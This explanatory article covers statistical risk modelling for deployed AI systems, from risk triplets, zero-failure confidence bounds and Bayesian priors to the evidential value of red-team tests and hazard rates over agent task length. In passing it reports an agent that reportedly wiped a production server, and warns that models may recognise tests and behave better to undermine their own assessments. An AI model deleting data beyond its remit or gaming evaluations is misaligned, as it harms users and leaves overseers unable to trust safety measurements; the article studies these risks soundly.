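# Probabilistic and Statistical Models of Risk from Deployed AI Systems

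## What a risk estimate for an AI system consists of

Probabilistic risk modelling of AI systems uses probability theory and statistics to estimate how often a deployed system will fail, how much harm the failures will do, and how reliable both estimates are. The systems range from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code, sending messages and deleting files. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the basic logic to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, but its use on AI is recent. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring a model's capabilities. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one, because it measures neither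 harm nor likelihood.

### The three questions

Touzet and colleagues build on the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the set of all these triplets.

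Take an invented company whose AI agent handles 1,000,000 office tasks a month: filing, editing, sending mail, clearing out old folders. Its severe failure is the irreversible loss of a client's records. Such things happen outside invented examples. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. For the office agent, a first set of triplets might look like this, with made-up figures:

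| Scenario | Probability per task | Expected number a month | Damage each time (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a file and staff restore it from a backup | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Agent destroys one client's records for good | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Agent destroys the shared archive of all clients | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 50,000,000 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives an expected loss of 50,000 dollars a month for both the second and third rows, but the company can budget for the second loss, while the third may force it to close. This is why Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also considers expected loss insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes. Kaplan and Garrick's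 alternative is a risk curve. The analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst, to find the chance of losing at least a given amount. The curve matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size increases.

The international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the European Union's AI Act defines it using the same components. Both definitions leave open how to interpret the components and how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that different interpretations, especially of the word "combination", can lead to different outcomes.

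A critic can always object that the table of scenarios omits the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this objection and added a last row, "other", for every scenario nobody has thought of. They then asked what probability to assign it. Some evidence is always available, because none of these scenarios has happened yet. Any that had would already have its own row. This lack of occurrences is substantial evidence after decades of reactor operation, but much weaker evidence for an agent that the company deployed last month.

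### Hazard, failure, exposure and severity

Everyday speech uses "risk" for several different things. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard whether someone crosses it in a rowboat or on a liner, but the risk is much greater in the rowboat. For the office agent, the hazard is its permission to delete files. (A hazard rate, by contrast, is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far.) A failure is the specified bad event, here a deletion that destroys a client's records. The failure probability is the chance that one use of the system results in a failure. Exposure is the amount of use, counted in queries, tasks, hours or miles, and severity is the size of the harm from one failure.

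Separating these parts of the estimate shows which one each safeguard changes. Withdrawing the permission to delete removes the hazard. A better model lowers the failure probability, a cap on the number of tasks lowers exposure, and a nightly backup moves most cases from the second row of the table to the first.

The distinction also guards against misreading published figures. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, analysed 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface and reported that 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible. This is not a failure rate, because an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, is often what the user wanted. If each office task consisted of one action and the same share applied, the agent would take 8,000 irreversible actions a month. If it destroyed one set of records a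 month, its rate of disastrous errors would be one in a million tasks, or one in 8,000 irreversible actions.

### How small probabilities add up

Suppose the agent's failure probability, p, is one in a million per task. The chance that one task passes without the failure is 1 − p. If the tasks are independent and share the same p, the chance that all n tasks pass is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

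1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.632.

So the company should expect np = 1 loss a month on average, and it has a 63% chance of suffering at least one in any given month. The number of failures follows the binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

With n in the millions this is awkward to compute, and a simpler formula does the same work. For small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np). Writing λ for the expected number np, the whole distribution becomes the Poisson distribution:

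P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 1, a month has a 36.8% chance of no loss, a 36.8% chance of exactly one, an 18.4% chance of two, and an 8.0% chance of three or more. The approximation error in the chance of no loss is about two parts in ten million.

The same formula shows how much the answer depends on exposure:

| Failure probability per task | Chance of at least one loss in a month | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
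|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1.0% | 11% |

Even if the failure probability is one in 100 million, the company has about a one in nine chance of destroying some client's records within the year. In applying this point to the law, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* distinguishes the event "this interaction causes harm," which may be very improbable, from the event "some interaction causes harm during the year," which may still be likely because the chances accumulate across users and over time. A claim that harm is unlikely therefore means little unless it specifies the event.

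### Randomness and ignorance

Even if the company knew p exactly, it could not predict how many losses would occur next month. This unpredictability is called randomness, or aleatory uncertainty. Paté-Cornell illustrates it with a balanced die. Each face has a known probability of one in six, but nobody can predict the next throw. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are also uncertain, which is called ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. The company has this kind of uncertainty if it cannot tell whether p is one in a million or one in ten million. More data reduces ignorance but not randomness. Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely ignorance, because the historical record is thin, outsiders have little access, and training produces internal workings that no engineer designed.

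Not knowing p also changes the arithmetic. Suppose the company thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million. The average is still one in a million, so the expected number of losses is still one a month. But the chance of at least one loss next month is now the average of 9.5% and 85%, which is 47%, down from 63% when p is known to be one in a million. The company also can no longer treat the months as independent, because each month's result is evidence about p. After a month without a loss, the probability it assigns to the lower value rises from 50% to 86%.

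Kaplan and Garrick called this approach "probability of frequency". They used "frequency" for the rate that would emerge from endless repetition, and "probability" for a degree of belief about that rate. In their terms, the agent's failure probability is a frequency. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan considered probability of frequency the most general and useful way to express likelihood because it makes the analyst's uncertainty explicit.

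An upper confidence bound is a ceiling on the failure rate that the analyst computes from test results by a fixed rule. If the testing were repeated many times, a 95% rule would give a ceiling at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. The percentage describes the rule, but readers often confuse it with the probability that the true rate lies below the particular ceiling computed from one round of testing.

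A posterior distribution does give probabilities of that kind. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior distribution over the possible rates. The analyst then updates it using Bayes' theorem, which gives more weight to rates that make the observed data more likely. The 86% above is a posterior probability, and it depends on the even prior. If the company had initially given the lower rate only a 10% chance, the same month of data would have raised that to 40%.

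Kaplan argued that this does not make the method a matter of personal opinion, because two people with identical information must reach identical probabilities. In practice, two people seldom have identical information, and when a new AI system has produced little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

### The conditions behind the number

An AI system's probability of failure depends on the conditions in which it is used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. That figure applies only in the expected operating environment, where the system should miss at most one person in a million.

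For the office agent, that environment is the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and situations it meets in real use. Suppose that 1% of its tasks are folder clean-ups, which fail with a probability of 90 in a million, and that the other tasks fail with a probability of 0.1 in a million. The overall failure rate is then almost exactly one in a million. If clients use the clean-up feature more and its share grows to 5% of tasks, the overall rate rises to 4.6 in a million without any change to the software, and the company should expect between four and five losses a month.

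Any such difference between the conditions of testing and use is called a distribution shift. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists two forms among the causes of AI failure. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as with the clean-ups. In concept drift, the correct response to the same input changes, as when a new rule requires the company to keep files that the agent was previously right to delete.

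### Why a pump is easier

For some machines, the estimate is based on a long record of failures. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* covers motor-driven pumps at American commercial nuclear plants, using failure reports from 1998 through 2022. It sorts the failures into a few modes, chiefly failing to start and failing to keep running. The pumps do the same job throughout the period and can fail in only a limited number of ways.

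Hardware fails at random, at a rate engineers can measure, but ordinary software fails systematically, meaning that the same fault causes a failure every time the same conditions occur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that software safety engineers therefore rely mainly on rigorous development, with stricter techniques where more is at stake.

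Failure scenarios are harder to list for AI systems, partly because the inputs are so varied. A client can ask the office agent for almost anything. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes this assumption as a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings, which can also fail in ways that hide the error. Much of the risk may therefore belong in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, which covers the scenarios that analysts did not list.

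The system being assessed also keeps changing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which change through retraining, new data and new tools, sometimes in updates that the system's owner does not control. A year of records may therefore cover four earlier versions of a system but not the current one.

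Copies of a model are identical, whereas two pumps differ at least in wear. The 63% figure assumes that losses are independent, but a flaw in one copy of the agent is a flaw in all of them. If a bad update destroyed forty clients' records in one afternoon and there were no other losses in a forty-month period, the average would still be one loss a month, but the chance of any loss in a given month would be 2.5%.

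People also adapt to the system. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may have been supervising differently rather than less. Because many users later stop approving every step, a test that requires such approval does not reflect how they come to use the agent.

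Finally, an AI model, unlike a pump, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that increasingly capable systems might undermine the accuracy of their own assessments.

### Kinds of evidence

Paté-Cornell's advice for systems with a short record is to draw on several sources at once, from operating data and tests to models and experts. For AI systems the main kinds of evidence answer different questions:

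- Mathematical theory: under stated assumptions, how low a failure rate can a given amount of failure-free testing or use support?
- Controlled tests: how often does the system fail on a chosen set of tasks?
- Simulated deployment: how often would a new version fail on the kind of work that users actually bring?
- Records of systems in use: how many failures have people reported, over how much exposure, and with what damage?
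- Expert judgement: what rates are plausible where data are missing?
- Risk models: how do the separate steps from hazard to harm combine into an overall probability and size of loss?

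## Theory: what a run of tests without failure can prove

Suppose the company puts its office agent through n test tasks and the agent destroys no client's records. If the failure probability is p per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% rule excludes every p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the upper confidence bound

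p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA.

| Test tasks, none failed | 95% upper bound, failures per million tasks | The same bound as odds |
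|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29,500 | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 2,990 | 1 in 334 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1 in 33,400 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001,000 |

To claim a failure probability of at most one in a million, the company therefore needs to complete 3,000,000 tasks without a failure, which is three months of its normal workload. Even then, it could be losing up to about one client a month.

The test is also hard to pass. An agent whose true loss rate is one in a million completes 3,000,000 tasks without a loss only 5% of the time. An agent ten times safer passes 74% of the time, and one a hundred times safer passes 97%. If one loss occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million tasks in total, with no second loss, to make the same claim.

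### The limit for life-critical software

The same arithmetic requires even longer tests for flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a typical requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 specimens in parallel would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten specimens.

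Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modeling, extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix its bugs. For one experimental program, the fitted trend reached the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to run several separately written versions and let them vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but confirming independence at such low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

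Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The office agent is closer to this case than to an autopilot, because the company can run thousands of copies at once on duplicate folders. Much of the effort then goes into checking whether each task destroyed anything. Butler and Finelli warned that such checks often take longer than running the program.

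Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a similar limit using Bayesian methods. Starting from a prior meant to express ignorance, they showed that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must therefore have already run for a billion hours without failing. They concluded that better statistics could not make up for the lack of evidence. Engineers might build a system that met the requirement and not know it until after a great deal of use.

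In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that this message still held, but rejected the fixed limits that others had read into their work, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to the accuracy of the simulation and of the check that labels each result. If the company's checker misses half of all losses, 3,000,000 tasks with no detected loss support a bound of only one in 500,000.

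According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How many miles for a self-driving car

The best-known application to AI is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars. Its benchmarks are the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence. The times in brackets assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, a larger fleet than any they knew of.

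| Event | Rate is no higher than the benchmark, after a test with no such event | Rate is known to within 20% | Rate is 20% better than the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

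The figure of 275 million miles comes from the same zero-failure bound, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes much more driving because enough deaths must occur to estimate it. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so a margin of 20% takes about 96 deaths. The comparison with the benchmark assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of showing it.

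Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. But larger fleets accumulate miles much faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks and called widespread deployment "the true test". Most of the driving that could establish safety therefore happens after deployment begins, which is one argument for releasing such systems in stages.

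### Why the prior dominates

The usual prior for a failure probability p is a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Here a and b act roughly like counts of failures and successes seen before the test. After k failures in n tasks, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). With no failures, the posterior mean is a / (a + b + n).

Here are three priors for the office agent. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for an analyst with little information. The third, Beta(1, 9,999,999), describes the belief of an optimistic engineer who expects one loss in ten million tasks.

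| Prior | Mean after 100,000 clean tasks, per million | Mean after 3,000,000 clean tasks, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 0.33 |
| Jeffreys | 5 | 0.17 |
| Optimistic | 0.099 | 0.077 |

After the same 100,000 clean tasks, the uniform and optimistic estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the optimist's estimate has barely moved from 0.1. This happens because the likelihood, (1 − p)^n, is nearly flat for p below about 1/n, so the posterior there keeps the shape of the prior. With n = 100,000, a clean run has a 99.0% chance if p is one in ten million and a 99.99% chance if p is one in a billion, so a clean run provides almost no evidence for one rate over the other.

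Even the two supposedly uninformative priors require different numbers of tests. For 95% posterior confidence in a failure rate below one in a million, the uniform prior requires about 3,000,000 tasks without failure, almost exactly the classical number, while the Jeffreys prior requires about 1.9 million. The company can therefore reach the same confidence with about a million fewer tests by choosing a formula for its convenience, even though that choice adds no evidence.

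### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only the beliefs that evidence can support. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach for safety claims that include expert judgement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars and to tests in which some failures occur.

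In this version, the analyst states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal g. The analyst also sets a lower limit on that probability, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the bound b that the developer wants to claim.

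The answer is a prior with all its weight on just two rates. When the test is clean, a weight of θ sits at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal, where a clean run supports it least. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above b, the lowest rate that breaks the claim, where a clean run counts against it least. The guaranteed confidence after n clean trials is

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

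Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a goal of one-hundredth of that rate. A developer who is 90% confident of having met the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim human-level safety with 95% confidence, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. A developer who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

For the office agent, take a goal of one loss in 100 million tasks and a claim of one in a million. Setting the formula equal to 95% gives n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − g):

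| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 755,000 |
| 95% | none |

Prior evidence thus reduces the testing needed only when it justifies more than about 50% confidence in a goal well below the claimed bound. The last row calls for caution because the claim there rests entirely on the engineers' belief. No amount of testing can support a bound below the goal, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect anything better than the goal.

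The advantage also disappears once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim of being 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles, while theirs, with 90% prior confidence, requires 79 billion. When the data include deaths, the least favourable prior puts the prior probability of a good car at the lowest death rate allowed, where even one death would be almost impossible.

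### When engineering evidence is good enough

The reply to the mileage argument is that testers always know something about how a system was built. Zhao and colleagues point to safety subsystems that do a simple job, such as stopping the car, without machine learning. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The office agent's equivalent would be a small program that intercepts every permanent deletion and moves the files to an archive the agent cannot access. If engineers can show that no deletion request gets past this program, 90% confidence may be reasonable even though nobody can verify the agent's language model.

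A good track record is weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an analyst who began in ignorance should put the next project's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. For the office agent, an earlier agent counts as a success only if it met the goal of one loss in 100 million tasks, and confirming that for one agent would take about 300 million tasks without a loss. The earlier projects would also have to be similar to the new one, and there was no accepted measure of similarity for software.

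Their 2011 article argues that because careful design and proof aim to remove every fault, they are evidence for the probability that a program is perfect, but provide little evidence about how often an imperfect program fails. This reasoning suits the deletion blocker much better than the agent. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. An analyst needs that figure to turn a proof into a prior.

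The detail in the test records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. While there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two. After one failure, an analyst who knows only that the monitor failed can regain 95% confidence with a finite number of further successes. An analyst who knows the type of failure may never regain it, if the prior evidence allowed that a good monitor would never fail in that way. This is because the least favourable prior assumes such a monitor, and the failure rules it out.

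When the prior evidence also set a minimum rate for each type of failure, recovery was possible but could take about 1,000 times as many successes as estimated from data that didn't separate the types. A cautious method can therefore give an optimistic answer when the records don't say which type of failure occurred. The office agent's log should at least distinguish a wrongful deletion from a refusal to delete, rather than recording both as "task failed".

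### What a clean red-team evaluation is worth

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, and public test sets for this contain hundreds or a few thousand prompts. Kaur asks how far a clean result should move someone who is undecided between two hypotheses: the model produces harm at an elevated rate p, or at an acceptable rate, set here at half of p. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For n clean prompts it is

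[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A ratio near 1 leaves them unchanged. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a clean run on it has very different value at different rates:

| Elevated rate against acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Probability of the elevated rate, starting from 50% |
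|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

In the first row, the clean run is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful answers, so even one harmful answer would have favoured the safer hypothesis. In the third row, the clean run provides almost no evidence.

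Kaur defines a testing budget's evidential ceiling as the largest shift in belief that one result within that budget can produce. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds of an elevated rate p, compared with p/2, only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. This threshold is not very sensitive to the chosen settings, since comparing p with zero instead lowers it only to 0.7 in 100,000. The office agent's rate of one in a million is far below both thresholds, and halving the odds there would take about 1.4 million clean tasks. Kaur does not say that any particular catastrophic behaviour is this rare, since those rates are largely unmeasured. A clean run still gives an upper confidence bound on the rate, which is one in 174 for 520 prompts.

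The limit applies to tests that rely on a rare event occurring by chance. A procedure that searches for the harm more actively can avoid it. If the procedure elicits the harm from an unsafe model with probability q₁ and from an acceptable one with probability q₀, each clean attempt has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, a skilled campaign of attacks with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 has a ratio of 1/9, so one clean campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A high attack success rate alone is not enough, because a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones provides no evidence when it fails.

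Measuring q₁ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour, and Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the rate. Estimating q₀ is harder. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the reply to the one before. If the target recognises the test and behaves better, the true q₁ is lower than the value measured on the reference model.

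Adversarial testing can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they cause failures in use. Testers might build folders with misleading names and try to trick the office agent into deleting the only copy of a client's records. If they fail, the company has good evidence that the agent lacks that weakness. To estimate losses per million tasks, the company still needs to know how often such folders occur in real work. Other techniques estimate the probability of rare outputs directly.

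### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the company generates its 3,000,000 tasks as 1,000 variations on each of 3,000 templates, and the agent handles all variations of a template alike. The test then amounts to only 3,000 separate trials, and the bound is one in 1,000. When independence is in doubt, more clean trials can even lower confidence. In Salako and Muhammad's calculations, the guaranteed confidence first rose with the number of clean trials but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long clean run may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

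The bound also applies to only one version of the system. A failure usually leads to a redesign, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign can make the earlier data obsolete. The 2020 study calculates how much the old record still counts after an update. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the analyst is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full. At 99% certainty the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds what the old version needed because Zhao and colleagues assumed 90% confidence that the old version met its goal, but only a belief that the new one is probably no worse. A company that changes its agent's model every few months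 may never finish a test of 3,000,000 tasks on one version.

The assumption that test inputs are representative of real use is the easiest to break without noticing. In the earlier example, folder clean-ups made up 1% of the office agent's tasks and caused about 90% of its losses. If the testers leave them out, the agent fails on average once in every 10 million test tasks and has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000,000. If it passes, the company would correctly claim a bound of one in a million for the tasks it tested, but that bound would hold for real use only by luck.

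Kaur states that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two red-team sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts therefore differ from ordinary use, but they may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

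## Theory: failures over time and failures that happen together

The formulas so far mostly assume that every task has the same chance of failure and that tasks fail independently. Real tasks differ in length, and an eight-hour job has more chances to go wrong than a five-minute one. Failures can also share a cause, so that several happen at once or two safeguards miss the same error.

### Survival and hazard

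Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. Its survival function, S(t), is the probability that no failure has occurred by time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate of failure at time t among the runs that have lasted that long. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the integral of the hazard rate from 0 to t, and S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

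If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt), the exponential distribution. The Weibull distribution lets the rate change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate falls during the run if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. For example, the rate falls for an agent that fails mainly by misreading the request at the start, and rises for one whose small errors accumulate in its notes.

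The shape k affects how the company should divide its work. When losses are rare, the chance of one during a task of length t is about (t/s)^k. Suppose the company merges ten short jobs into one task ten times as long. With a constant rate (k = 1), the long task carries ten times the risk of a short one, so the total stays the same. With k = 0.6, the long task carries about four times the risk, and merging cuts the total by about 60%. With k = 1.5, it carries about 32 times the risk, and merging roughly triples the total.

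### The half-life of an AI agent

The research organisation METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often AI agents complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if long tasks were chains of subtasks and failing any subtask meant failing the whole task.

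An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task therefore has a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four. The longest task it can complete with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its 50% horizon. For a 99% chance, that is 0.0145 hours, or 52 seconds. For an 80% chance, the ratio is 0.32. METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

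Failure here means not completing the task, which is usually harmless, so the half-life does not estimate how often the office agent destroys records.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A Weibull fit to METR's data had put k below 1 for every model, typically near 0.6, and at about 0.37 for humans. A rival reading, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treats the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty, like an opponent's rating in chess. In the simplest version, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on a task of t hours with probability 1/(1 + t). All the models in this table agree on 50% at one hour:

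| Model | Success at four hours | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 20% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 31% | 0.04 seconds |
| Length as difficulty | 20% | 36 seconds |

The second and fourth rows agree at one hour and four hours but differ by a factor of 12 at 99%. Ord reports a similar gap between the Weibull fit and METR's own curve, which fits slightly better but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The two curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates and diverge only at the extremes, where telling them apart would require far more data. We therefore can't tell from METR's results which curve is right at 99%, a success rate that much useful work requires.

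### Whether the rate really falls

The average hazard across tasks can fall over time even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 an hour and the other half a constant rate of 2 an hour. Average success is 52% at one hour. If the overall failure rate were constant, success would be 7% at four hours, but it is 34% because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier half. Ord's 2025 paper mentions this possibility in a footnote.

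Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull fit across tasks gives only a lower limit on the shape parameter k within them. A fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Running each task more than once distinguishes these cases. If the rate within tasks is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. The matching single task is shorter than two hours if the rate rises and longer if it falls.

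This method found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, all five leading models in the older data release showed a rising rate, as did three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. This result is fragile, though, because no leading model showed a clear rise when the newer data was restricted to tasks that METR had timed people doing.

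The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, running 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop. If office tasks behave the same way, longer tasks are riskier from the start, and the company cannot distinguish this from a hazard that rises along the way using only success rates at the end of tasks. It can check by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed points.

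### Reliability apart from average accuracy

Two agents can both succeed on half of their tasks and be very different to work with. One always succeeds on the same half, so the company can learn which jobs to give it. The other has an even chance on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with a measure of outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a given task, the score is the average over tasks of

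(2p̂ − 1)².

The predictable agent scores 1, and the other scores 0 over many runs. With the study's five runs per task, the other agent would average 0.2 by chance.

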